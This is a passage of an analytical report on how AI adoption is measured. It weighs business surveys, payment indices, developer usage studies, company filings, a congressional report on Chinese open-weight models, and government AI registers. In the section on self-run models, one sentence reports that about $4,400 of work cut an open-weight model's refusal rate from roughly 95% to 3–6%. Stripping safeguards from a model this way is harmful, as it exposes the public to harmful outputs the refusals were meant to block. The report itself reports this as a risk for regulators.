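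Without employment weights, 69.4% of the firms in the SBU used AI, but that sample has far too many large firms. Since Allen's argument is partly about sampling, we can also test it by working out what the BTOS would have found with the same mix of firm sizes. Applying the BTOS rates above to the SBU's sample gives 0.382 × 23 + 0.149 × 27.9 + 0.195 × 33.5 + 0.274 × 40.7, or 31%. The SBU's rate is more than twice that, even though the BTOS rates come from almost a year later, when more firms used AI. The standard error for the SBU's 1,032 replies is about 1.4 points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

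Even if every American firm with 250 or more employees had used AI, and smaller firms had used it at their autumn 2026 rates, the employment-weighted total would be only 68%. So most of the gap between the two business surveys must come from firms of similar size giving different answers.

### What counts as a yes

Part of the reason is probably the SBU's list of technologies, which may help respondents remember what they use, as Eurostat's list does. The SBU's figure falls from 78% to 54% when it covers only large language models. That is 13 points above the BTOS figure for workers' tasks, which are mostly uses of generative AI. The two surveys' results are therefore fairly close for chatbots and similar tools, but much further apart for AI in general.

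The disagreement matters for safety rules because it seems largest over AI other than chatbots, such as the fraud checks in a firm's payment software. The two surveys' questions also differ in other ways, so the list's effect is plausible but unproven.

Firms may also need less AI use to answer yes in the SBU. Allen suggests that BTOS respondents may still think the question is about substantial use, after the bureau spent two years asking only about use in producing goods or services. If one employee's use is enough for a yes, nearly every large firm qualifies. Suppose that 5% of workers, spread at random across the economy, use a chatbot. The chance that a firm has at least one user is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% with 10 employees and 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99% with 100. The employment-weighted rate would then exceed 70%, although only 5% of workers used AI.

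Other surveys of executives suggest that this kind of light use is common. In the Dallas Fed's *Texas Business Outlook Surveys* (2026), two-thirds of firms used AI in May 2026, but mostly in trials or among a small share of employees. Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* quotes a regional survey in which more than 60% of service firms used AI, usually with few workers involved. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, call adoption among the American firms they surveyed "widespread but shallow".

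### Do executives know better?

The SBU is the American part of the four-country project by Yotzov and colleagues, who surveyed nearly 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 69% of firms use AI. They argue that senior executives are in the best position to know how their firms use it.

| Country | Who runs the survey | Respondents in senior posts | Share using AI | Weights |
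|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | 70% | 78% | Employment |
| Britain | Bank of England | Over 90% | 71% | Employment |
| Germany | Bundesbank | Over 90% | 65% | Employment |
| Australia | Macquarie University | 87% | 59% | None |

The 69% is an average of these four rates, weighted by the number of replies in each country. Because three of the rates use employment weights, it is closer to a share of jobs than of firms, and it would be wrong to multiply it by the number of firms in a country. The SBU's unweighted 69.4% is a different figure that covers only the United States. The British panel also leaves out businesses with fewer than ten employees.

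The February 2026 version of the paper objected that BTOS respondents are typically not executives and so may not know about their firm's AI use, and it described McKinsey's survey as a paid internet survey whose respondents might not really be executives. Yotzov and colleagues contrasted McKinsey's 88% with 9% from the BTOS, but the first figure is from 2025 and the second from February 2024, so some of that difference was growth. The March revision dropped the direct criticism of the two surveys but kept a general warning that paid online surveys of a particular group can attract impostors, who made up as many as 80% of respondents in one study by Chandler and Paolacci. The Atlanta Fed pays its panel nothing, and its staff recruit members by telephone and check who they are.

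Those checks are a strength because they show that respondents are executives, but they don't show that executives know more about AI use. In the BTOS, about 10% to 11% of respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025. If all of those firms had used AI, the firm-weighted rate would have risen from 18% to about 29%. This supports Allen's conclusion that respondents' lack of knowledge is probably not the main reason for the gap, although the calculation leaves out people who wrongly answered no.

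Differences between countries also don't support the idea that senior respondents report more AI use. The United States has the smallest share of senior respondents and the highest rate of AI use. This is weak evidence because the countries differ in many other ways. The Census Bureau could test the idea properly by sending the same question to an executive and to the usual respondent at a few hundred firms.

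Executives might also overstate their use of AI because investors and boards expect it. Allen raises this possibility, and notes that executives expect larger productivity gains from AI than workers do. Over the next three years, executives in the four countries expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while American employees expect it to raise productivity by 0.9% and employment by 0.5%. But 91% of American executives said AI had made no difference to productivity over the past three years, and 28% of executives across the four countries said they did not use it themselves in a typical week. Executives trying to look up to date would probably have given more flattering answers, so this pressure seems unlikely to explain much of the difference between their answers and those of workers.

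Selection is the hardest explanation to assess. Managers who agree to join an unpaid monthly panel may run better organised firms that are quicker to take up new software. Yotzov and colleagues show that the American panel resembles US firms by industry and region, and that growth in its members' sales and employment has tracked the national figures for a decade. However, before comparing the growth figures, they rescaled the panel's to have the same average and spread as the official ones. The comparison would therefore not reveal whether the panel's firms always grew faster than the rest of the economy, or whether they were unusually quick to adopt AI.

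BTOS also has a low response rate, so the firms that answer it may not be representative either. The list of technologies and the low threshold for answering yes probably explain more of the remaining gap than executives' better knowledge does, but nobody can tell how much selection adds to it.

### Staff use that employers do not report

The worker survey and the BTOS disagree even when firms are weighted by employment. About 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, while firms that reported using any AI in a business function employed only 32% of workers. If both figures are right, at least 9% of workers, or more than a fifth of those who used generative AI, did so at employers that did not report using AI. The true share is probably much higher, because not everyone at a firm that reports using AI uses it. If half of them did, they would account for 16 of the 41 percentage points,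 and workers at other firms would account for the remaining 25.

Some of those workers have jobs that the BTOS leaves out, such as government work and self-employment. Online survey panels may also attract people who are comfortable with new software, which would make the 41% too high.

The BTOS figure for tasks is also 41%, but the two numbers are not evidence for each other. The BTOS figure counts everyone employed at a firm where workers use AI for tasks, including those who never use it. It would measure the same thing as the worker survey only if every employee at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did.

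Even with the SBU's higher figure of 54% for large language models, 76% of employees at those firms would have to use generative AI to account for all the workers who used it. That is hard to believe when executives in Texas describe use as limited to a small share of staff. Many people probably use chatbots at firms whose managers do not know about it or do not count it.

Early workplace surveys found a fair amount of shadow AI, meaning AI use without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2025) also describes informal use of AI at work as widespread in Germany. Allen doubts that shadow AI is still a major reason for the differences between surveys, because executives now report such high adoption. That is a good argument about the SBU, since secret use by staff could not make executives report more AI, but it doesn't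 explain why so many workers use AI at firms that told the Census Bureau they did not use it.

Employers approve of some AI use that they don't report. A manager may let staff draft emails with a chatbot and still answer that the business does not use AI. The troubling case for a safety rule is a recruiter who judges applicants with a personal chatbot account, because an employer who didn't know about this would tell an official in good faith that it does not use AI.

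Only workers can report this kind of use, and one survey now asks them about specific tasks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, extended the Real-Time Population Survey in August 2025. They ask for a worker's detailed occupation, then ask about AI use in the ten most important tasks for that kind of job. These tasks are more specific than any of the business functions in the BTOS, but the questions cover only generative AI.

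### Who answers McKinsey's survey

McKinsey's 2026 survey has the highest rate, at 89%. Tinkoff and colleagues ran it online from 4 May to 8 June and weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP to adjust for differences in response rates. This weighting changes the balance between countries, but not between large and small companies within a country, so the rate still reflects the many respondents at billion-dollar organisations.

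The respondents also seem to be unusually keen on AI. McKinsey put one question only to people who use AI in their own roles, and at least 1,490 of the 1,719 participants (87%) qualified. In the same quarter, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. Seniority explains part of the gap, since 72% of the 1,490 were senior managers or above, but only 72% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI in a typical week. About a third of the participants (552) had also completed the previous year's survey, which suggests McKinsey draws heavily on people who already follow its work.

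The trend is also less reliable because McKinsey has used four definitions of AI use since 2017. The first was use in a core part of the business or at scale, and the latest is regular use in at least one function.

The survey is more useful for learning what large organisations do after adopting AI. For example, 54% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue say they are scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third at smaller ones.

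### Choosing a figure for a policy question

Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of businesses that use AI, the worker survey for the share of people who use generative AI at work, and the SBU as an upper limit on how many people have access to AI tools through their jobs. This advice is sensible, and the employment-weighted BTOS rate adds a useful lower estimate.

| Policy question | Most suitable figure | Main weakness |
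|---|---|---|
| How many employers would a duty on all AI users reach? | BTOS, firm-weighted: 18% in late 2025 | Respondents may overlook AI inside ordinary software |
| How many people work for an employer that uses AI? | Between the BTOS's 32% and the SBU's 78% | The range is very wide |
| How many workers might need training in generative AI? | Real-Time Population Survey: 45% in spring 2026 | It leaves out every other kind of AI |
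| How far have large companies taken AI? | McKinsey's survey | Its respondents are probably keener on AI than most |

An agency planning inspections would expect about 1 million AI users among the 5.8 million American businesses with employees if it used the BTOS rate for late 2025, but 4.5 million if it mistook the SBU's 78% for a share of firms.

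## Payment records, usage logs and company documents

Survey answers depend on what respondents know and remember, and on how they interpret the question. Invoices, usage logs and annual reports avoid those problems because businesses produce them whether or not anyone asks about AI. But each records only some kinds of use, and the companies that hold the records decide what outsiders can see.

### What Ramp counts as adoption

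The Ramp AI Index is the share of Ramp's US business customers that paid for an AI product or service in a given month. It was 55.9% in September 2026, and Benaich says it covers more than 85,000 businesses. Payments of any size qualify, so a law firm with one $20 subscription counts the same as a software company that spends $200,000.

Ramp handles bills as well as cards, so it can track its customers' bank transfers. Stevens (2026), Ramp's director of applied sciences, reports in *Payrolls to Prompts* that transfers make up 66% of the spending in Ramp's data. Ramp matches each payment to a seller using its own merchant database because card networks' category codes are too inconsistent. It then uses the seller's name and the line items on receipts and bills to decide whether the customer bought AI.

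Payment records work well for tracking spending on a seller such as OpenAI, whose products are nearly all AI. They work badly for Google, which includes its Gemini chatbot in its Workspace office software, because the invoice looks the same whether staff use Gemini daily or never. In December 2025 the index showed 4.3% of businesses paying Google for AI, and Kharazian warned that this was probably an undercount. Stevens, who was studying whether firms had replaced freelancers with AI, left out Google, Meta and Microsoft because their AI sales were too hard to separate from their other sales.

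The index also misses free tools and personal accounts. It could count a hospital group that buys recruitment software with AI scoring as a non-adopter, if Ramp files the vendor under ordinary software, while counting a dental practice that stopped using its chatbot but forgot to cancel the subscription as an adopter. An official enforcing New York's hiring law would be more interested in the hospital group.

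### Ramp's customers and everybody else

Because of these gaps, the index understates AI use among Ramp's customers. It probably overstates use among American businesses as a whole, because those customers are unusual. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) compares its rate of 50.4% with the Census Bureau's 18.9% and describes its customers as more "tech-forward" than typical firms. It also argues that adoption is probably higher than 50.4%, since the index leaves out free tools. That is a fair conclusion about Ramp's customers but not about the country. The 85,000 businesses in Ramp's data equal about 1.5% of the 5.8 million with employees, so the national rate depends almost entirely on other firms.

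Ramp's customer base also keeps changing. An earlier account of its data put the number of businesses at more than 50,000. If half of 50,000 customers pay for AI and 35,000 new customers join, 64% of whom pay for AI, the index rises from 50% to about 56% even if no firm starts or stops paying for AI. Nobody outside Ramp can tell how much of the actual rise came from new customers joining. Ramp could show this by publishing a second series limited to businesses that have been customers throughout.

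A larger sample removes some of these doubts. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* applies a similar method to 4.6 million firms that operated between 2019 and 2025, more than fifty times as many as in Ramp's data, and looks for payments to more than 500 AI tools. A firm counts as a user if it paid at any time in the year, which should give a higher rate than Ramp's monthly test would for the same firms. Like Ramp's data, it omits free tools, software that firms build for themselves and AI inside other products, so both data sets could miss the hospital group's CV screener.

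The St. Louis Fed recently added 14 of Ramp's series to FRED, its free database of economic statistics, which gives them a much wider audience. The series titles refer to adoption "by Ramp Businesses", but the post announcing them, *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), reports that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September. An official who took that literally would expect about 3.2 million employers to be using AI, while the latest BTOS rate implies roughly 1.4 million. The post does list the index's main gaps further down, including that it doesn't measure how intensively firms use what they buy.

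### OpenAI's study of its business customers

AI developers can measure directly how heavily customers use their products, because every message passes through their computers. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the largest published study of organisations' use of a chatbot, is based on such records from OpenAI. All five authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors from universities. The data cover ChatGPT Enterprise, a paid version of the chatbot that an organisation's administrators manage centrally, and include organisations that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2026.

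The researchers built several samples from these records.

| Sample | Size | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| All ChatGPT Enterprise organisations, week by week | Not stated | Messages, active users and tokens |
| Organisations with known industry and job titles | 1,764 organisations, 17.4 million messages | Use by type of job and seniority |
| A subset with classified messages | 973 organisations, 8.7 million messages | The tasks that people use it for |
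| US public companies | 417 companies | Financial accounts |

Automated systems classified the messages, and no researcher read individual ones. Writing, communication and summarising information were the most common uses. Marketing staff sent more messages than executives did, and people early in their careers sent many more than senior colleagues did.

The total text that the system produced for these customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025, output grew about fourfold. For every unit of text produced in June, output therefore rose by about 6 units, about 3 of which came from existing customers. An adoption rate would miss this half of the growth, because those customers already counted as adopters.

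Public companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise are larger and more valuable than those that do not, and spend more on research and overheads relative to their size. To avoid revealing how many large customers OpenAI has, the researchers used only a random sample of the public companies they had matched to accounts, and did not disclose what fraction they sampled. The sample has 417 companies and the comparison group has 11,784. The sampled users are therefore 3.4% of the 12,201 companies in total, which understates the adoption rate by an unknown amount.

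The comparison group also includes firms that use other developers' products. The study removed companies known to buy other OpenAI products, but a company that had bought Claude for its entire staff would still count as a non-adopter. Chatterji and colleagues point out that this probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The problem matters more now that Anthropic, Claude's developer, has become the provider that the largest share of Ramp's customers pay, according to the St. Louis Fed's post.

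The study leaves out personal accounts, smaller business plans and the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. In the hospital example, if the group had ChatGPT Enterprise, the data would include the marketing office's leaflets but not the applicants' CVs, because the recruitment vendor sends those through the API.

The samples by job and by task also have some survivorship bias. They cover use 26 weeks after adoption and include only accounts active then, so they leave out organisations that gave up within six months and their reasons for doing so.

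OpenAI still knows precisely which organisations hold enterprise accounts and how much each one uses them, but only aggregate results are public. A regulator with the power to demand the data on each organisation would have two of the five facts about deployment for thousands of organisations.

### Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which measures AI use based on what people ask its chatbot. Software compares each anonymised conversation with descriptions of work tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and assigns the conversation to the closest task. Adding up the tasks gives each occupation's share of all conversations. Anthropic released five rounds of data covering December 2024 to February 2026, and the last three separate the consumer chatbot from business use through the API.

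The index infers an occupation from a conversation's content and does not identify the user's job, so a teacher's request to fix a spreadsheet macro would presumably count toward programmers' share of Claude usage.

The conversations are also far from representative of work. According to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of business ones, but only 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

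Researchers often turn such data into an exposure score for each occupation, which measures how much AI can do or assist with its tasks. They then test whether employment has fallen in the more exposed occupations. Yin and Ogut show how the platform's mix of users affects the score. They define a representation ratio, ψ, as an occupation's share of the platform's conversations divided by its share of employment. Leaving aside other errors, the measured score is ψ times the true exposure.

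For consumer Claude, ψ is 32 / 3.4, or 9.4, for computer occupations and 0.7 / 8.8, or 0.08, for food preparation. If AI can help with 60% of a programmer's tasks and 10% of a cook's, their true exposures differ by a factor of six, but their scores would be 5.6 and 0.008, a factor of about 700. Collecting more conversations from the same platform would not fix this, because the mix of users would stay the same.

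### Swapping one platform for another

To test whether this affects conclusions, Yin and Ogut built ten versions of an existing exposure score, which combines ratings of what AI can do in each task with an occupation's share of conversations. They changed only the source of the conversation shares, using several rounds of data from consumer Claude, several from business Claude, and data from Microsoft Copilot. They ran the same regression with each version on 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024, comparing how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed occupations.

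The choice of source changed the size of the estimated effect by a factor of up to 1.9. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed lost 0.12 percentage points of employment with the earliest consumer Claude data and 0.22 points with the latest. Switching from consumer to business Claude data reversed the sign of the effect in every round of data that had both, though the company and classification method were the same.

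Yin and Ogut then divided each score by ψ to weight each occupation by its share of jobs. The estimated effect shrank by 93% for the Anthropic score and was no longer statistically significant. For Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce as a whole, it shrank by 42% and remained significant.

Reweighting may overcorrect. Programmers use Claude heavily partly because it is good at programming, so some of the difference that reweighting removes is real. Reweighting also cannot correct for differences inside an occupation, such as when the nurses who use chatbots have unusual duties. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range. The true value lies inside that range only if selection inside occupations works in the same direction as selection between them, which researchers cannot check with any current data source.

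Yin and Ogut illustrate what this error could cost with a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund, divided among occupations according to their exposure. Under the platform's ranking, 39% of the money goes to occupations that the reweighted ranking does not class as exposed. A safety agency that used raw conversation shares to decide where to send inspectors would make a similar mistake and spend much of its time at software companies.

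### Annual reports

Companies also describe their use of AI in documents, and researchers have turned the text into numbers. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law forbids materially false statements in these filings, which makes them more reliable than press releases. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large listed American companies, and the study covers 510 because membership changed between 2016 and 2025.

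The researchers pulled out every paragraph containing a term from a list of AI keywords and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate them on a five-point scale. They checked the results by hand and adjusted the scale and instructions.

| Score | Meaning | Example from the 2024 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence of current use | Everest, an insurer, mentions AI only as a source of new regulation |
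| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing for it | Best Buy trains shop staff in AI so that they can help customers |
| 3 | AI in particular products or processes | Fiserv, a payments company, uses AI in customer service and against fraud |
| 4 | AI in production, with expected financial results | FedEx uses AI to make its operations more efficient |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and finances | Meta uses AI to rank what its users see |

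In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5, 10% scored 4, and 18% gave no sign of using AI. Of the companies that scored 4 or 5, two-thirds were technology companies.

The scale ranks companies by how much AI matters to their business, not by how much it can harm people. Yu and colleagues label a score of 3 a pilot, but Fiserv's report describes fraud checks that are already in use and can block an innocent person's payment. In 2025, 85% of the banks in the index scored 3, so an official who read "pilot" as "not yet in use" would overlook most of the banks in the index.

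A low score is even weaker evidence. Companies have to report what is material to investors, and the software a retailer uses to sort job applicants rarely is, so the retailer could leave it out of its 10-K for years without saying anything false.

### Job advertisements

Job advertisements show more about particular tasks. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) uses nearly all online US job postings from 2017 to September 2024, from the data company Lightcast, which labels those that mention generative AI skills or tools. Schubert measures a firm's adoption by the share of its postings with that label, and tests whether firms that hired more remote workers during the pandemic later took up generative AI faster.

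A job advert names the employer and the role, and sometimes the tool. If a hospital group advertised for a recruiter with experience of AI screening software, an official enforcing New York's law would have a better lead than any adoption rate. But adverts tend to reflect a firm's official practice, as Schubert notes, so they would not reveal staff using chatbots on their own initiative.

Job adverts miss firms that aren't hiring and tools that employers consider too ordinary to mention. They can also overstate AI use, since a company that advertises for generative AI skills may be building AI products to sell rather than using them in its own work. Schubert excludes adverts from staffing companies, which is sensible for a study of firms' own hiring. But New York's law covers employment agencies as well as employers, so an official would need to include them.

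### Why agreement between industries is not enough

To check their scores, Yu and colleagues averaged them by industry and compared the averages with two other sources. The correlation was 0.76 with BTOS adoption rates for 2023 and 2024, and 0.87 with the Ramp AI Index for 2025. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no such relationship.) Schubert similarly found that in industries whose job adverts mention generative AI more often, companies also talk more about using it in calls with investors.

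These results are good evidence that the measures rank industries in roughly the right order, but poor evidence of how much AI each industry uses. If adoption in construction, retail and finance is 5%, 10% and 20% in one source and 15%, 30% and 60% in another, the correlation is exactly 1, even though the second source's figures are three times as high.

The scores correlate closely with both the BTOS and the Ramp index, whose national rates in spring 2026 were 18.9% and 50.4%. At least one of those rates must be far from the true rate for American business, and policymakers can't tell which from the correlations. The comparison with the BTOS also used the survey's old, narrower question.

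Two sources can agree on how common AI is in each industry without agreeing on which firms use it. Suppose a city has ten banks and each source finds three of them using AI. Both give an industry rate of 30%, but the first may have flagged banks A, B and C and the second D, E and F. If the same happened in every industry, the industry rates would still correlate perfectly. To show that a text measure finds the right firms, researchers would have to compare it firm by firm with something more reliable, such as confidential BTOS answers. Yu and colleagues could not do this because the survey's public results go down only to the industry level, and they stress that the large companies in their sample differ from the businesses in both comparison sources.

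A legislature can reasonably use any of these measures to decide which industry to examine first, since software and finance rank near the top in all of them. It should not use them to estimate how many firms a rule would cover.

### Models that firms run themselves

Unlike the missing uses described so far, use of an open-weight model may not involve a supplier that knows its customer. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training, and anybody can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer then receives no payment or messages.

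Suppose the hospital group's programmers download an open-weight model and build a CV screener with it. OpenAI and Anthropic would have no record of the screener, since neither supplied the model. If the group rents computers to run it, a payment company such as Ramp would see a bill for computing, which looks much like a bill for hosting a website. The 10-K and the job adverts may not mention the screener. A survey could still catch it if the person who answers knows about the programmers' work.

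Firms can also change the model. The Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model refused roughly 95% of harmful requests in one assessment, but an estimated $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarizes a congressional report. Two firms that accurately report using the same model may therefore be running systems that behave very differently. The developer also has no list of customers to warn if it discovers a dangerous fault.

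### What the House investigation found

That congressional report is the most thorough official attempt so far to find out who uses such models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published it on 20 November under their Republican chairmen's names. It covers open-weight models from China, and its first finding is that American companies already use them widely but much of the use is "hard to track".

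During their seven-month investigation, the committees requested documents from three companies and received briefings from them. They also drew on classified briefings, talks with AI developers and security executives, and a joint advisory by US security agencies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details of what the companies told the committees.

| Company | Chinese model | Use |
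|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run | Several, apparently including stock-taking |
| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot AI | Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor |

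For Airbnb, this supplies most of the five facts that a regulator needs about a deployment, far more than any survey or payment index does. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so a search for such payments would have missed both. Anysphere's customers were even further removed from the original developer. They were paying an American company, and the origin of Composer 2 became public only when an independent programmer identified the model it was built on.

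The evidence is much more limited for the wider economy. Bot Mutiny quotes the committees' description of the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". All three are technology companies with strong engineering teams, the kind of firm one would expect to run its own models. The chairmen's foreword mentions pharmacies and banks that send automated texts, but as examples of AI in general, and does not connect them to Chinese models.

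The committees investigated Airbnb mainly because its chief executive had said publicly that it was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Their letter to DoorDash cited a founder's post on X, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that relies on CNBC's reporting. A company that used the same models without saying so publicly would probably not have received a letter.

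For the wider economy, the available figures measure downloads and adapted versions of models rather than deployments. According to Bot Mutiny, the report puts Chinese models at 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over a year. A downloaded model can serve a million customers or go unused, and DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models that may never have gone into service. The USCC, the China commission that advises Congress, counted more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen on the repository Hugging Face in March 2026. That figure includes hobbyists' experiments but misses versions that firms adapt for their own use and don't upload.

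Usage figures exist for OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many companies' models. Chinese models took the top three places there by tokens in October, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Tokens are a closer measure of actual use than downloads, but OpenRouter's customers, who shop around between models, probably care more about price than most buyers do. The figures also leave out models that firms run on their own servers.

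The report establishes that some large American companies depend on Chinese models for everyday work, and it gives good reason to think that others do. Its claim that such use is already widespread across the economy is plausible but rests on much thinner evidence. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes an inquiry into where the models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them. Measuring how widely the models are used was not among the committees' stated aims.

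Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that one of the report's 12 recommendations is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot from such a list, and the hospital group would learn which model scores its applicants. The government, however, would not learn which hospitals had bought the product or whether they use it to reject people. The Trump administration is also considering whether to make companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters. That rule would identify only companies using models from one country, and a dangerous hiring tool can just as easily run on an American model.

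## Registers of individual AI systems

Unlike an AI bill of materials, a register can show who uses each AI system and for what purpose. So far governments have mostly registered their own systems. The United States and Britain publish lists of the AI systems in their agencies. The European Union is planning a database that will also cover private developers. New York City makes employers publish audits of their hiring tools, which amounts to a register spread across the employers' websites.

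### Counting applications instead of firms

A hospital group that uses AI to draft leaflets and to flag suspicious scans counts once in a business survey. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that researchers should count the individual application instead, meaning a technology put to a particular purpose in a particular business function of an organisation. Economists who study AI want to know four things:

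- whether a use is new to the market or only to the organisation (novelty)
- whether the organisation bought the system or built it (sourcing)
- what the system is for (purpose)
- what type of technology it is

None of these questions has a single answer for a whole firm. For example, a hospital group that bought an AI system to read scans and built its own to screen CVs is both a buyer and a builder.

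Castellacci reviewed 44 recent firm-level studies of AI. Only four recorded what the AI was for. Another 13 recorded the type of technology, and 17 recorded how firms obtained it. In 11 of those 17, the data could show only one kind of firm. A patent database, for instance, contains no firms that merely buy AI. None of the 44 studies recorded whether a use was new to its market. The count of four is somewhat strict, because it excludes studies that record only the business functions where AI is used, such as *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

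Castellacci's own categories of purpose (efficiency, serving customers or citizens, and research) would not help a safety regulator much either. Efficiency includes both software that looks for lesions during a colonoscopy and GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. A regulator needs the same unit of analysis but different categories.

### The US federal inventory

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, sets the rules for the largest register in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Every agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence services must list its AI uses once a year, whether it bought or built the system and whether the AI is a separate product or part of other software. The list includes pilots, systems still in development and systems retired since the previous year.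 An agency that uses no AI must say so on its website.

The form has up to 23 fields, including the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, the vendor and whether it uses personal data. For systems in full use that the agency judges to be high-impact, nine more fields cover matters such as testing before deployment, independent review and whether people can appeal against a result. The form records the user, the system, the function and some information about the people affected. It has no field for how many people the system affects or how often staff follow its output, so even this register lacks the fifth fact, scale.

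Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) states that 56 federal agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives a 2024 total of 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, which would make the rise 69%, although the article calls it "more than double". The higher 2024 total probably includes agencies that filed late. With either total, some of the growth may have come from more agencies filing.

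The total also includes AI that is not in use. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 use cases were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The total leaves out 20 common office uses, such as drafting documents, generating code and transcribing meetings, which agencies only certify that they have unless they judge a particular use high-impact. If all 56 agencies had all 20 and listed each one separately, the inventory would gain 1,120 entries, or 31%, without any change in what the government does.

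Castellacci calls the inventory "close to a census", which is fair for the existence of systems in civilian agencies but less so for their details. Only 1,140 entries, about a third, had enough information for Castellacci to classify them by purpose, technology and sourcing. Some fields are legitimately blank, because the required fields depend on a system's stage and risk. Among the 44% of entries that give the sourcing, agencies had bought 37% of the systems, built 36% and combined the two approaches for the rest. No other source so far routinely lists systems built in-house.

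GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared earlier inventories from 23 civilian agencies with the federal requirements and told 15 of the agencies to add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. This method works well for finding incomplete entries, but it would not reveal a system that nobody had reported. To find unreported systems, an auditor would need an independent list, such as software contracts or the programs installed on an agency's computers.

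### Britain's algorithmic transparency records

The UK register covers fewer systems but asks for more explanation of each. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government departments, and their attached public bodies that deal with the public, to publish records of certain "algorithmic tools", which include statistical models as well as AI. A tool needs a record if it interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect people. Councils and other public bodies can publish records voluntarily.

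The policy's examples show how much depends on the use rather than the technology.

| Technology | Needs a record | Does not need one |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Digitising paper applications for a public service | Digitising documents for an archive |
| Language model | Summarising the public's replies to a consultation | A civil servant summarising a meeting with Copilot |
| Prediction | Scoring the risk of harm associated with a detainee | Forecasting staffing needs |
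| Matching or recognising | Spotting drivers who are using a phone | Matching records of the same person to clean up a database |

Most of these lines are sensible, but the last is doubtful. If the program merges the records of two people with the same name, one of them could later lose a benefit because of the other's income. The department would have already decided that the tool made no significant decision, and the public would have no record they could use to question that judgment.

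The register held 125 records when the OECD's AI policy site published the article *Designing transparency for government AI*, and 141 when Castellacci counted them in August 2026. The article reports that the government met its commitment to publish records of all in-scope tools by the end of 2025. That commitment was rather narrow. It covered only tools that departments had identified as of March 2025, and it excluded the departments' associated public bodies, including the prison and probation service, where a risk score can matter a great deal.

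The British list has about one twenty-fifth as many entries as the American one. This is weak evidence about which government uses more AI, because the American inventory includes internal tools and systems still in development, and Britain doesn't require records of either.

Enforcement is mild. Departments seeking approval for some kinds of digital spending must explain how they are meeting the requirement, but under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), those that say they are not meeting it are not automatically refused.

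### The planned EU database

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Under the text adopted in 2024, the developer (the Act says "provider") must register each system before selling it or putting it into service. Public authorities that use such a system must also register their use, but private organisations that use one need not.

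In the hospital example, the recruitment vendor would register its CV screener once. A public hospital using the screener would probably have to add its own entry, but a private hospital group using it would not add one, so an official could not find the group in the database. If the private group had built the screener itself, it would count as the provider and would have to register.

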